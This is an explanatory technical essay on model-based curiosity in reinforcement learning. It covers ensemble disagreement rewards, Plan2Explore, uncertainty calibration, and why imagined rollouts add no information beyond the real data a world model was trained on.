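# Why model-based curiosity still needs real-world data collection

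## A curious agent with a learned world model

Model-based curiosity is a method of exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. A curious agent earns reward for improving its knowledge of its environment, whether or not it accomplishes anything else. A model-based agent also has a learned model that predicts how the environment will behave, which it can use to work out which actions would probably teach it the most. It can do much of its exploring inside this model. It still has to act in the real environment sometimes, because the model can reveal gaps in the agent's knowledge but can't supply the missing information.

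### A robot arm and a block

One example is a robot arm at a table, with a camera overhead and a wooden block within reach. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses a similar example to explain its method. The arm can push the block but cannot predict how it will move. The block might slide straight ahead, or it might pivot because there is a lead weight inside one end.

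The agent is the program that chooses the pushes. The environment is everything outside the agent's learned predictor that responds to its actions, here the motors, table, block, and camera. At each step the agent receives an observation (here an image), chooses an action, and receives the next observation. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each observation comes with a number called the reward, which might be 1 when the block reaches a painted square and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

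The environment determines how the block responds to a push. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes this in the standard way as a probability distribution, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The agent isn't given this distribution, so it learns an approximation, called a world model, by fitting it to records of what happened after earlier actions.

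Once the agent has a world model, it can chain predictions together. It starts from the current image, picks a push, predicts the result, and picks another push from there, repeating this for any number of steps. The resulting sequence is an imagined rollout, which the agent produces without moving the robot. In a real trial, the agent carries out an action, or a whole episode of actions, in the environment and records the outcome. The literature uses "rollout" inconsistently. Oh reserves it for imagined sequences and calls real ones "trajectories", while *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) uses "roll-outs" for episodes that the agent actually executes.

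Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". In practice, this means replacing the painted square with a reward that depends on the predictor itself. The simplest version, which Schmidhuber had proposed earlier, rewards the agent whenever the world model's prediction is wrong. This sends the agent to places where there is something to learn, but also to some where predictions are wrong and there is nothing to learn.

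### Two reasons for a wrong prediction

The agent's uncertainty about the lead weight is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing data. The agent has never pushed that end of the block, and a few pushes would remove this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data the agent gathers. Its sources, according to Pathak and colleagues, include noisy observations (a television showing static), noise in carrying out the action (a slipping gripper), and actions with random results (flipping a coin).

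For example, suppose the agent trains five predictors, each from a different random starting point, on the same handful of pushes. They predict that a push on the untested end will move the block 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. The agent then tries the push several times, and the block moves 3 centimetres each time. After retraining, all five predictions are close to 3 centimetres, because the uncertainty was epistemic and the new data removed it.

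On a different push, the arm's rubber tip slips half the time. The block travels 8 centimetres when the tip grips and 4 when it slips. After a hundred tries, all five predictors give the average, 6 centimetres, so each is wrong by 2 centimetres every time. An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep repeating this push forever. If the agent is instead rewarded for disagreement, which is the variance among the predictions of several models trained on the same data, it gets no further reward from this push and moves on to others.

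Schmidhuber had already identified this problem in 1991 and proposed a different solution, rewarding the agent for changes in the predictor's reliability instead of for the predictor's errors. Both solutions aim to make the agent seek errors that more data can remove.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest, because whether an uncertainty is reducible depends partly on what the agent can sense and what its models can represent. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an arm handling a bunch of keys. Nothing about the keys is inherently random, but predicting where each one ends up is so hard that an agent chasing prediction errors could get stuck playing with them. But a pressure sensor in the arm's tip might make the slips predictable, so the agent could learn from what had looked like noise.

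### The loop, step by step

Plan2Explore is a good system to follow through a full cycle because its design is simple and it clearly separates planning from acting. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that explores from 64 by 64 pixel images alone, with no task reward. The agent receives a task only after exploring, and tries to solve it using the world model it has built.

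The agent begins with a dataset from a few episodes of random actions. Then it repeats the following cycle:

1. It trains the world model on the dataset. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict how that state changes with each action. Working with compact states makes it practical to predict thousands of sequences in parallel.
2. It trains the ensemble on the same dataset. The ensemble is a set of five small networks, each of which predicts the features of the next image from the current latent state and action.
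3. It trains the exploration policy in imagination. The world model produces imagined rollouts that start from recorded images, the ensemble's disagreement at each imagined step serves as the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to collect more of it.
4. It executes that policy in the environment.
5. It adds the resulting observations to the dataset and goes back to the first step.

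(The published pseudocode folds the last two steps into one line.)

For example, the random episodes might include only pushes on the light end of the block on the table. In step 3, the agent then finds that the ensemble's predictions for pushing the other end vary widely. Because it plans over several steps, it can find that it must first turn the block around to reach that end, even though turning it is quite predictable and brings little reward. In step 4, the arm turns the block and pushes, and the block pivots. Step 5 stores the images, and the ensemble trains on them in the next pass. Its predictions for that push become more similar, so the reward for repeating it falls and the agent has to find something else to try.

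Only step 4 collects new data from the world. Steps 1 and 2 use data the agent already has. Step 3 uses the models from steps 1 and 2, and its imagined rollouts start from states the agent has already recorded. Step 5 is bookkeeping. If an engineer disconnected the motors and ran the other four steps for a week, the dataset would not grow. More computation might improve the predictor up to a point using the same pushes, but it would not add a push on the heavy end.

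Step 3 is still useful, because a policy trained in imagination can aim for states that the agent has never visited. With older curiosity methods, the agent generally had to reach a new state before it could calculate how surprising the state was and learn to go back there. By then, as Sekar and colleagues point out, the state was no longer new. Disagreement depends only on the current state, the proposed action and the models, so the agent can compute it before acting. Pathak and colleagues call their version of this reward "purely a mental simulation". But because the agent can compute disagreement without observing the outcome, disagreement contains no information about which outcome will occur.

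### Where the loop came from

Planning in a learned model and seeking out data to improve it both date from the start of the 1990s. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a family of agents in which one process works "alternately on the world and on a learned forward model of the world". His 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already allowed for the model being frequently wrong. Schmidhuber, also in 1991, noted that Dyna used its model to limit the number of real-world experiences it needed, but objected that existing systems chose those experiences by ad hoc rules such as random search. In an artificial world of 100 states, some of which reacted randomly, his curious agent reduced its model's error up to ten times faster than random search did, though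 it still calculated its reward after each action. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, described an agent that calculates before acting. It plans for expected information gain, which is how much, on average, the outcome of an action would change its beliefs, measured in bits. They derived the optimal plan for a fixed number of steps, found that the computation required grows exponentially with that number, and noted in passing that an action without the observation that follows it cannot change what the agent knows. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, approximated expected information gain with an ensemble of neural networks, which made it usable in larger and continuous environments, and Plan2Explore extended the approach to images.

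### What counts as real

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, recommends doing as much simulated exploration as possible, because it leaves fewer opportunities for catastrophe. An agent could perhaps learn in simulation what is dangerous and then act more conservatively in the real world. But some real-world exploration will "probably always be necessary", because simulators cannot perfectly reproduce many complex situations.

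The passage covers simulators in general, including hand-written ones, but a learned world model is worse in some ways. An engineer can write gravity and friction into a simulator before collecting any data, while a world model trained from scratch has only the recorded pushes and whatever its design lets it infer from them. For pushes close to the recorded ones, the learned model may well be more accurate, since it was trained on this particular block and table. But curiosity leads the agent to try pushes unlike those, where the learned model has the least data.

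When researchers in this field write that an agent acted "in the environment", they usually mean that it acted in another computer program. Sekar and colleagues ran every Plan2Explore experiment in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark of simulated bodies. In *Plan2Explore*, a plain-language account of the system, Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak (2020) list real-world robots as a direction for future work. Shyam and colleagues used an artificial chain of states and tasks built on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Pathak and colleagues used Atari games and simulated worlds, but they also tested their method on a physical Sawyer arm that learned to handle objects.

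A benchmark simulator can stand in for the table and the block when the question is where the agent's information comes from. The simulator lies outside the agent's learned model, and the agent can't read its equations, so the agent has to act to find out what the simulator will do. An experiment in the simulator is therefore a fair test of whether the agent chooses informative actions.

A simulator is a poor stand-in for a physical robot when estimating the time, labor and repairs that exploration would require. One of the Plan2Explore experiments gives the agent 1,000 episodes of exploration, or about a million steps. At an assumed rate of 20 steps a second, a physical arm would need about 14 hours of continuous motion. Somebody would also have to put the block back whenever it fell off the table, whereas the simulator resets automatically. Rybkin and colleagues report that their agent's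 curiosity led it to jump, run and flip. This is excellent practice in simulation, but a physical robot that taught itself to flip would need repairs.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also warns that a coherent exploration strategy pursued over many steps could do more harm than random actions. An agent that moves its arm at random will mostly knock the block around, while one that can plan might carry the block to the edge of the table because it has no data on what happens there.

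Anyone who wants to move a curious agent from benchmarks to real-world use needs to know which real actions it must take no matter how good its world model is. They also need to know whether planning with that model reduces the number of those actions or makes them riskier.

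## How imagined exploration chooses where to gather data

A curious agent can imagine thousands of pushes in the time it takes to carry out one. To choose which one to carry out, it needs to score each imagined push by how much it expects to learn from trying it for real. Plan2Explore uses the disagreement among its models' predictions as the score, and many later agents use the same formula or a similar one.

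### The disagreement reward

The formula for disagreement uses an ensemble of $K$ one-step predictors, which look only one action ahead. Given a state $s$ and an action $a$, predictor number $k$ outputs $\mu_k(s,a)$, its prediction of the next observation. The agent averages the $K$ predictions and then calculates their variance around that average:

$$\bar{\mu}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(s,a), \qquad D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar{\mu}(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

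In Plan2Explore each prediction is a long list of image features, but the calculation works the same way for a single number, such as how far the block moves. The five earlier predictions for a push on the untested heavy end were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. Their mean is 6, so the differences from the mean are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 40. Dividing by $K-1=4$ gives $D=10$ square centimetres. If, after many pushes on the light end, the same predictors give 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 centimetres for a push there, $D$ is 0.005, and the reward for the push on the heavy end is 2,000 times as large.

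The variance shrinks where data is plentiful because all the predictors learn from records of the same environment by reducing their squared error. They start with different random weights and go through the records in different orders, and Pathak and colleagues also give each one a different random sample of the records. These differences stop mattering when many pushes have been recorded in one spot, because only the average recorded result minimizes the error. With no recorded pushes there, each prediction depends on the predictor's starting weights and the nearest records.

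Neural networks generalize, so the predictors can also agree about untried pushes that resemble recorded ones. The agent therefore does not have to test the block at every millimetre.

### Disagreement as an estimate of information gain

The theoretical argument for using $D$ comes from the statistics of experimental design, which Sekar and colleagues trace back to work by Lindley in 1956. The aim there is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain. Let $w$ stand for the unknown parameters of the best model of the environment, and $h$ for the next observation. The agent's uncertainty about $w$ is its entropy, $H(w)$. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Expected information gain is the average drop in this entropy after the agent sees $h$:

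$$I(h;w \mid s,a) = H(w) - H(w \mid h,s,a)$$

This is very hard to calculate directly, since the agent would have to work out its new beliefs about an entire neural network for every possible outcome. But the quantity is symmetric. Observing $h$ reveals as much about $w$ as knowing $w$ would reveal about $h$, because both differences equal $H(h)+H(w)-H(h,w)$. So the agent can calculate the same number from its predictions of the next observation:

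$$I(h;w \mid s,a) = H(h \mid s,a) - H(h \mid w,s,a)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was correct. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part.

For example, suppose the agent considers two models equally likely, and the block can either slide or pivot. If one model predicts a slide for certain and the other a pivot for certain, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the right model would remove all of it, so the push is worth 1 bit. If both models give each outcome a 50% chance, the total is again 1 bit, but knowing the right model would remove none of it, so the push is worth nothing. If one model gives a 90% chance of a slide and the other a 90% chance of a pivot, the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.47 bits would remain once the agent knew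 the right model, so the push is worth about 0.53 bits.

Sekar and colleagues get from this formula to the variance by assuming constant noise. They treat each predictor's output as a bell curve centred on $\mu_k(s,a)$, with the same width $\sigma$ for every predictor, state and action. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so the second term is constant and does not affect the choice of action. The remaining term is the entropy of the five curves mixed together, which is greatest when their centres are far apart. That entropy has no convenient formula, so they use the variance of the centres, $D$, in its place.

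The fixed width matters when some actions are noisier than others. Two pushes might both have a disagreement $D$ of 10, while the variance of the real noise, $\sigma^2$, is 1 for one push and 25 for the other. If the agent's beliefs about the average outcome also follow a bell curve, one trial gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+D/\sigma^2)$ bits of information. That is about 1.7 bits for the steady push and 0.24 for the noisy one, but an agent that uses $D$ scores them equally. Sekar and colleagues note that their method still applies when noise varies, because it then measures information about the average outcome. But the agent will need many more repetitions of the noisy push to get that information.

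### Training on imagined disagreement

The agent now has a score for each push, but it still needs a policy that gets the arm into position to make the high-scoring ones. To train this policy, Plan2Explore uses $D$ as the reward for Dreamer, an earlier algorithm that learns behaviour inside a world model. Dreamer's actor network chooses actions, and its value network estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onward.

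At each step of an imagined rollout, the actor picks an action and the ensemble calculates $D$ for it. The training procedure then adjusts the actor so that similar rollouts will produce more disagreement. It can calculate the direction of this adjustment because the agent's own networks compute every stage from action to reward. If the reward depended on what the real block did, the calculation would also need equations for the physical table, which the agent doesn't have. Pathak and colleagues used this method for short sequences and left longer ones to future work.

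The agent can calculate this reward before visiting a state, so Sekar and colleagues call what it measures expected novelty. The older curiosity rewards measure retrospective novelty, which the agent can calculate only after the visit. Sekar and colleagues ran experiments to test how much having the score in advance helps.

However, retrospective novelty can capture mistakes that all the predictors share. Suppose all five predict that a push will move the block 8 centimetres, and it moves 3. The prediction error is 5 centimetres, so a retrospective reward registers the mistake. But because the predictors' disagreement is zero, an agent that relies on disagreement has no incentive to make the push and may never discover the mistake.

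### When the predictors agree and are wrong

A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often and how far it is wrong. Expected novelty is only as good as the calibration of the ensemble, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that ensembles and similar methods can't be fully calibrated, even in principle. They start from a standard result in statistics. For squared error, it splits a predictor's average error into three parts:

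$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Variance is how much the predictors would differ if the agent repeated the training with different random choices and different data. Bias is how far their average is from the truth. Disagreement estimates part of the variance but none of the bias, because measuring bias requires knowing the truth.

The demonstration uses a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where the data has almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data is noisy. An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty should be high on the left. But the networks had all been trained with regularization, a standard technique that favours simple functions, and they all missed the wiggles in much the same way. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was therefore low there, and its errors were wrongly attributed to noise. Plan2Explore's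 predictors have a fixed noise level, so a shared error like this can't be attributed to noise and doesn't appear in the score at all.

A shared bias like this causes some bad predictions, and in exploration it can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. If the agent has pushed only evenly weighted blocks, all five predictors may have learned the same rule and may make the same prediction for the block with a heavy end. The policy then gets no reward for pushing the heavy end. Unless the agent hits that end by accident on the way to something else, no such push enters the dataset, and the predictors go on agreeing.

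Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found a blind spot shared by five predictors in a world model for driving, which they trained on 96,000 frames from the CARLA driving simulator. They used a small classifier to test whether the model's latent state still encoded the presence of an obstacle. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen obstacle scene scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.85 when the latent state included the current camera image, and fell to 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. Disagreement among the five predictors had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen, so it did not reveal that the model was losing information about the obstacle. The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates, and none in tests without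 them.

Disagreement can't be used to detect obstacles, because five predictors that all predicted the obstacle correctly would also agree. The failure here is that they agreed while information about the obstacle was disappearing. Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model, and they had fitted their classifier to states that included a camera image, which may explain some of the decline.

### When noise passes for ignorance

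The opposite mistake is to keep returning to a place where there is nothing left to learn. Rewarding disagreement among predictors avoids this in the long run, since they all converge on the average outcome. Training several predictors takes extra computation, so *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tried to separate reducible from irreducible error with a single world model. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much error will remain for each action once the world model has finished learning. The agent's reward is the world model's current prediction error minus this estimate.

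They tested it in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the other half, the pattern is random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's world model predicted the learnable half:

| Reward for exploring | Final error on the learnable half (mean of five runs) |
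|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Drop in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent that sought prediction error got stuck in the random half almost immediately and learned almost nothing. The second row shows a simple version of Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy, which rewards improvement in prediction. It did worse than random movement. A single update gives a very noisy measure of improvement, and random movement works well in a small grid without walls. Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of their comparison, so their experiment doesn't show that a critic works better than ensemble disagreement. Their reward also can't be computed until the agent has the real next observation.

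The critic is also limited by the particular world model it is trained with. It learns how much error that model will be left with, including error on anything the model is too small or too poorly trained to learn. The agent therefore treats such things as noise, even if a better model could have learned them. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of a limited model, because the agent moves on from things it can't learn in practice.

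### Errors in long rollouts

So far the score has applied to a push from a state the agent has observed. In a rollout, every state after the first is predicted from the one before it, so small errors can compound. This would be less of a problem if disagreement rose with the error, because the agent could then tell how far to trust the rollout.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement among predictors reliably indicates uncertainty in recurrent state-space models, the type of latent world model that Plan2Explore and Dreamer use. They trained models on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task, and added an ensemble of five one-step predictors. They then compared 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement was a good guide to uncertainty for a single step, but often not over a long rollout. Rollouts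 that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back toward states that were common in the training data. The predictors gave similar predictions for those states, so disagreement fell even though the rollout no longer matched what the simulated body would have done.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues looked at a model that works directly with a body's positions and speeds instead of images. When its rollouts went wrong, they became unstable and the model's disagreement rose, which at least gives a warning. The evidence for the drift comes partly from two-dimensional plots of the best run on each task, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation that isn't yet definitive.

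In the block example, suppose an imagined push sends the block over the edge of the table, and the dataset contains no images of falling blocks. The world model might next predict something close to the most common images in the dataset, with the block back on the table. $D$ would be high for one step at the edge and low afterward. The agent might still try the edge, but the rollout would give it no reason to explore what comes after the fall. Berger and colleagues also found that imagined rewards were too high when the familiar states were ones where the agent had done well. For an agent rewarded for disagreement, imagined rewards would probably be too low in unfamiliar regions.

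A rollout can also look normal because the world model ignores something that matters physically. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) studied DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, trained to make a simulated two-legged body walk. They varied the floor's friction in 13 steps, from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The policy's reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth, because the walker could no longer keep its gait.

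For each level of friction, they gave the world model the first five observations from the altered floor and had it imagine the rest of a 64-step rollout, about 1.6 seconds of walking. They then measured how much the body's vertical motion departed from constant speed, as it does whenever a foot lands or slips. In the simulator, this measure rose as the floor became more slippery, with a slope of −0.22 against friction when both were on logarithmic scales. In the imagined rollouts, the slope was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.096 to 0.082), so there was no detectable response to friction.

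This world model had only experienced normal friction, so Schäfer and colleagues trained another one on floors with random friction across the whole range. Its imagined rollouts still showed no detectable response to friction, although the difference from the simulator was no longer statistically clear. Five observations also cover only an eighth of a second, less than one stride, and may not contain enough evidence of how slippery the floor is. The study covers one simulated body and doesn't measure disagreement, so it can't show that an ensemble would have missed the change. But an ensemble calculates its disagreement score from imagined states, so the score will stay the same if friction doesn't affect those states.

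### Counting evidence instead of comparing predictions

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, argue that these failures have a common cause. Most uncertainty scores come from the predictions, and a network can make a confident prediction about something it has no data on. Their system, LucidWM, tries to estimate how much data stands behind each prediction. It treats the raw outputs of the world model's prediction network as amounts of evidence and adds them up to get a total, $S$. The doubt about a transition is then

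$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

where $W$ is a constant, for example 2. With $S=198$ the doubt is 0.01, and with $S=2$ it is 0.5. Wen and colleagues show that an ordinary DreamerV3 model in effect assigns $S=198$ to every transition, including those it has never experienced. LucidWM's training pushes $S$ down everywhere except where recorded transitions hold it up. Trust in a rollout is roughly the product of $1-u$ over its steps, so ten steps with a doubt of 0.1 each leave a trust of about 0.35. This allows for a rollout that has wandered back to familiar states, because one doubtful step lowers the trust in every step after it.

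One evaluation compared LucidWM with seventeen other uncertainty scores on four kinds of world model. In one test, the models trained in a maze before a door opened to a previously sealed room. A good score should be higher in the new room. With DreamerV3, the AUC was 0.77 for LucidWM, 0.31 for the entropy of the prediction, and 0.33 for an ensemble of latent predictors like Plan2Explore's. An AUC below 0.5 means that the score was usually lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze. The room had the same walls as everywhere else, so the model made sharp predictions about it. Ensembles don't always fail this test, though. With EMERALD, a different type of world model, the latent ensemble reached 0.83, compared with 0.96 for LucidWM.

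LucidWM also raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated body, while the entropy score caught none of them. In a single navigation example, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty score was high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. A curious agent would instead treat a high score as a reason to keep going. The developers ran these tests on their own method, and nearly all of the tests measure how well it detects unfamiliar situations. They don't show that an agent exploring by this score would build a better world model.

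Ordinary disagreement can still be useful. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues gave DreamerV3 extra reward for disagreement and discarded imagined rollouts in which too many states had unusually high disagreement for their position in the sequence. After 100,000 training steps of simulated highway driving in CARLA, this agent scored 476, compared with 375 for plain DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391, but its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449. The filter can remove only rollouts with high disagreement, so it would miss those that Berger and colleagues describe, where disagreement falls while the rollout is still wrong.

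Better calibration would rank the agent's possible experiments more accurately, but it wouldn't reveal their outcomes. The models' disagreement about the heavy end of the block is 10 whether that end will move 3 centimetres or 30. Adding 20 centimetres to all five predictions would also leave the score at 10, because the formula subtracts the mean. Running more rollouts through the same models adds no evidence about what will actually happen.

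## Why imagined outcomes cannot settle a disagreement

An agent whose models disagree about what a push will do cannot settle the disagreement by imagining the push a thousand times and counting the results, because its own models produce those results.

Suppose the agent has narrowed its explanations of the block to two models, A and B. They fit the recorded pushes equally well, so the agent considers them equally likely. If the arm pushes the block at one untested spot, the chance that it slides is 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B.

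### What a real push is worth

The agent averages the two models' predictions and gives a slide a probability of 0.55. Its total uncertainty about the outcome is 0.993 bits, of which 0.595 is aleatoric, so it expects to gain about 0.40 bits of information from one real push.

Bayes' rule turns the outcome of the push into a new belief:

$$P(A \mid \text{slide}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.55} \approx 0.82, \qquad P(A \mid \text{no slide}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.45} \approx 0.11$$

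The effect of repeated pushes is easier to follow using odds. Each slide multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each failure to slide divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. If A is correct, nine pushes in ten produce a slide, and the odds grow by a typical factor of $4.5^{0.9} \times (1/8)^{0.1} \approx 3.1$ per push. At that rate, about four real pushes move the odds from even to 99 to 1. Individual runs vary, since four slides in a row give odds of 410 to 1, while three slides and one failure give only 11 to 1.

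### The average of the agent's future beliefs

Before the push, the agent can already calculate both of the beliefs it might end up with. Weighted by their probabilities, they average out to the belief it has now:

$$0.55 \times 0.82 + 0.45 \times 0.11 \approx 0.5$$

This holds for any experiment and any number of models. Let $a$ be the action and $o$ its outcome. Then

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(A \mid o,a) = \sum_o P(A)\,P(o \mid A,a) = P(A)$$

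The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second uses the fact that A's probabilities for all possible outcomes add up to 1. A Bayesian agent therefore expects its belief after an experiment to equal, on average, its belief before. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain that if an agent could predict which way its beliefs would move, it would have moved them already. In the example, a rise is slightly more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, so the two cancel.

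The agent can still predict how much its beliefs will change. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, measure the information gained from an observation by the divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. By this measure, a slide would yield 0.32 bits and a failure to slide 0.50 bits, which again averages 0.40 bits. An agent whose initial uncertainty is finite can gain only a finite amount of information. Here the most it can gain is 1 bit, its entire uncertainty between A and B.

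The agent can work out the value of the experiment without running it, but its belief in model A stays at 0.5. The outcome of a real push does not depend on the agent's beliefs. If A is correct, the block slides nine times in ten, and the agent's belief in A after one push will average 0.75, compared with 0.25 if B is correct. A real push therefore moves the belief toward the truth on average, although the agent cannot know in advance which direction that is. An imagined push drawn from the agent's current beliefs produces a slide 55% of the time whichever model is correct, so it has no tendency to move the belief toward the truth.

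### Why more processing does not help

The argument so far assumes an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and neural networks do this only roughly. The data-processing inequality covers any program at all. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it this way. Let $W$ be the unknown thing of interest, here the way the block responds to pushes. Let $X$ be data collected from it, and $Y$ anything that a program computes from $X$, with or without random numbers. Then

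$$I(Y;W) \leq I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Imagined rollouts are a case of $Y$. A world model trained on recorded pushes produces them, so they cannot contain more information about the block than the recorded pushes did.

The proof takes two lines. The information in $X$ and $Y$ together can be split up in either order:

$$I(X,Y;W) = I(X;W) + I(Y;W \mid X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W \mid Y)$$

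The term $I(Y;W \mid X)$ is the information about $W$ that the rollouts add to the recorded data. It is zero because, once $X$ is fixed, $Y$ depends only on the program and its random numbers, neither of which is connected to the block. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

Imagined outcomes give no new information to an agent that keeps its records. Suppose the agent makes one real push, updates its beliefs, and then samples one imagined push from them. An observer who had seen neither the real push nor the updated beliefs could learn something from the imagined one, because the block is more likely to slide in imagination if the real block slid. The observer would gain about 0.09 bits from the imagined push, compared with 0.40 from the real one. The agent gains 0 bits because it already has the record of the real push, and sampling more imagined pushes doesn't change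 this.

The inequality applies only when the program has no contact with the block except through $X$. If the program can consult something else that depends on the block, such as a camera or a person who has handled it, any new information comes from that source.

### Counting imagined pushes as evidence

Suppose a programmer mistakenly lets the agent treat imagined pushes as observations. The agent samples an outcome from its current beliefs, updates those beliefs as if the push were real, and repeats. If the first imagined push is a slide, belief in A rises to 0.82, which raises the chance that the next one is a slide from 0.55 to 0.77. Chance results early on make similar results more likely, until the agent is almost certain of one model.

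It becomes certain about as fast as it would with real pushes, because the procedure is mathematically the same as picking one of the two models by a coin toss and then generating data from it. The evidence looks excellent and the coin toss decides what it supports. The table compares ten real pushes with ten imagined ones when B is the correct model:

| The agent's odds after ten pushes | Real pushes | Imagined pushes |
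|---|---|---|
| At least 99 to 1 for B (correct) | 96.7% | 48.4% |
| At least 99 to 1 for A (wrong) | under 0.1% | 46.5% |
| Neither | 3.3% | 5.1% |

With more imagined pushes, the last row falls to zero. The agent then always ends up certain but is right only half the time, because its certainty is only as reliable as the belief it started with. If it had started with one real slide and a belief of 0.82 in A, it would end up certain of A in 82% of runs.

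Statisticians use observations simulated from a model to measure uncertainty. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) builds on a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. If a Bayesian keeps generating observations from their own predictions and updating on them, the estimate settles on a value that is a random draw from their starting beliefs. In one demonstration, Fong, Holmes and Walker drew ten real observations from a bell curve with a true average of 2, which gave an estimate of 1.84. They then generated 1,000 further observations from the model's predictions and repeated this many times. Each run settled on a different value, and the spread of these values closely matched the uncertainty left by the ten real observations.

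Imagining an outcome many times shows how uncertain the agent is. If the agent imagines it only once and keeps the answer, it is wrong to treat its uncertainty as resolved, because that answer is just one sample from the outcomes it considers possible.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar mistake, called "self-delusion", in agents that imitate experts. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from watching the expert but isn't told where the prize is. When the model predicts the expert's behaviour, it can correctly infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. But suppose the model now chooses a box itself, at random from its predictions. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, it will conclude that the prize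 is in whichever box it picked.

Their remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which breaks the link between the action and whatever the expert would have known:

$$P(\text{prize in box } a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in box } a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

They conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". This rule applies to anything the model generates, and in an imagined rollout the model generates both the actions and their effects. An imagined slide should therefore be treated as the model's own output, not as evidence, which leaves the belief in A at 0.5.

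### Ensembles and their own predictions

An ensemble can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, five predictors estimated that a push on the heavy end of the block would move it 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. Suppose a programmer adds these predictions to the dataset as if they were recorded outcomes, then trains every predictor on all five. Their predictions all move toward the average, 6 centimetres. Disagreement falls from 10 to nearly zero, and so does the reward for making the push. A real push would have moved the block 3 centimetres, but the agent now has little incentive to try it.

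A predictor trained only on its own predictions does not change, because it already reproduces them perfectly and so has no error to correct.

Plan2Explore avoids both outcomes because Sekar and colleagues train its world model and ensemble only on recorded data. A bad rollout can waste a real trial by sending the agent somewhere uninformative, but its predictions can't enter the records as observations of the block.

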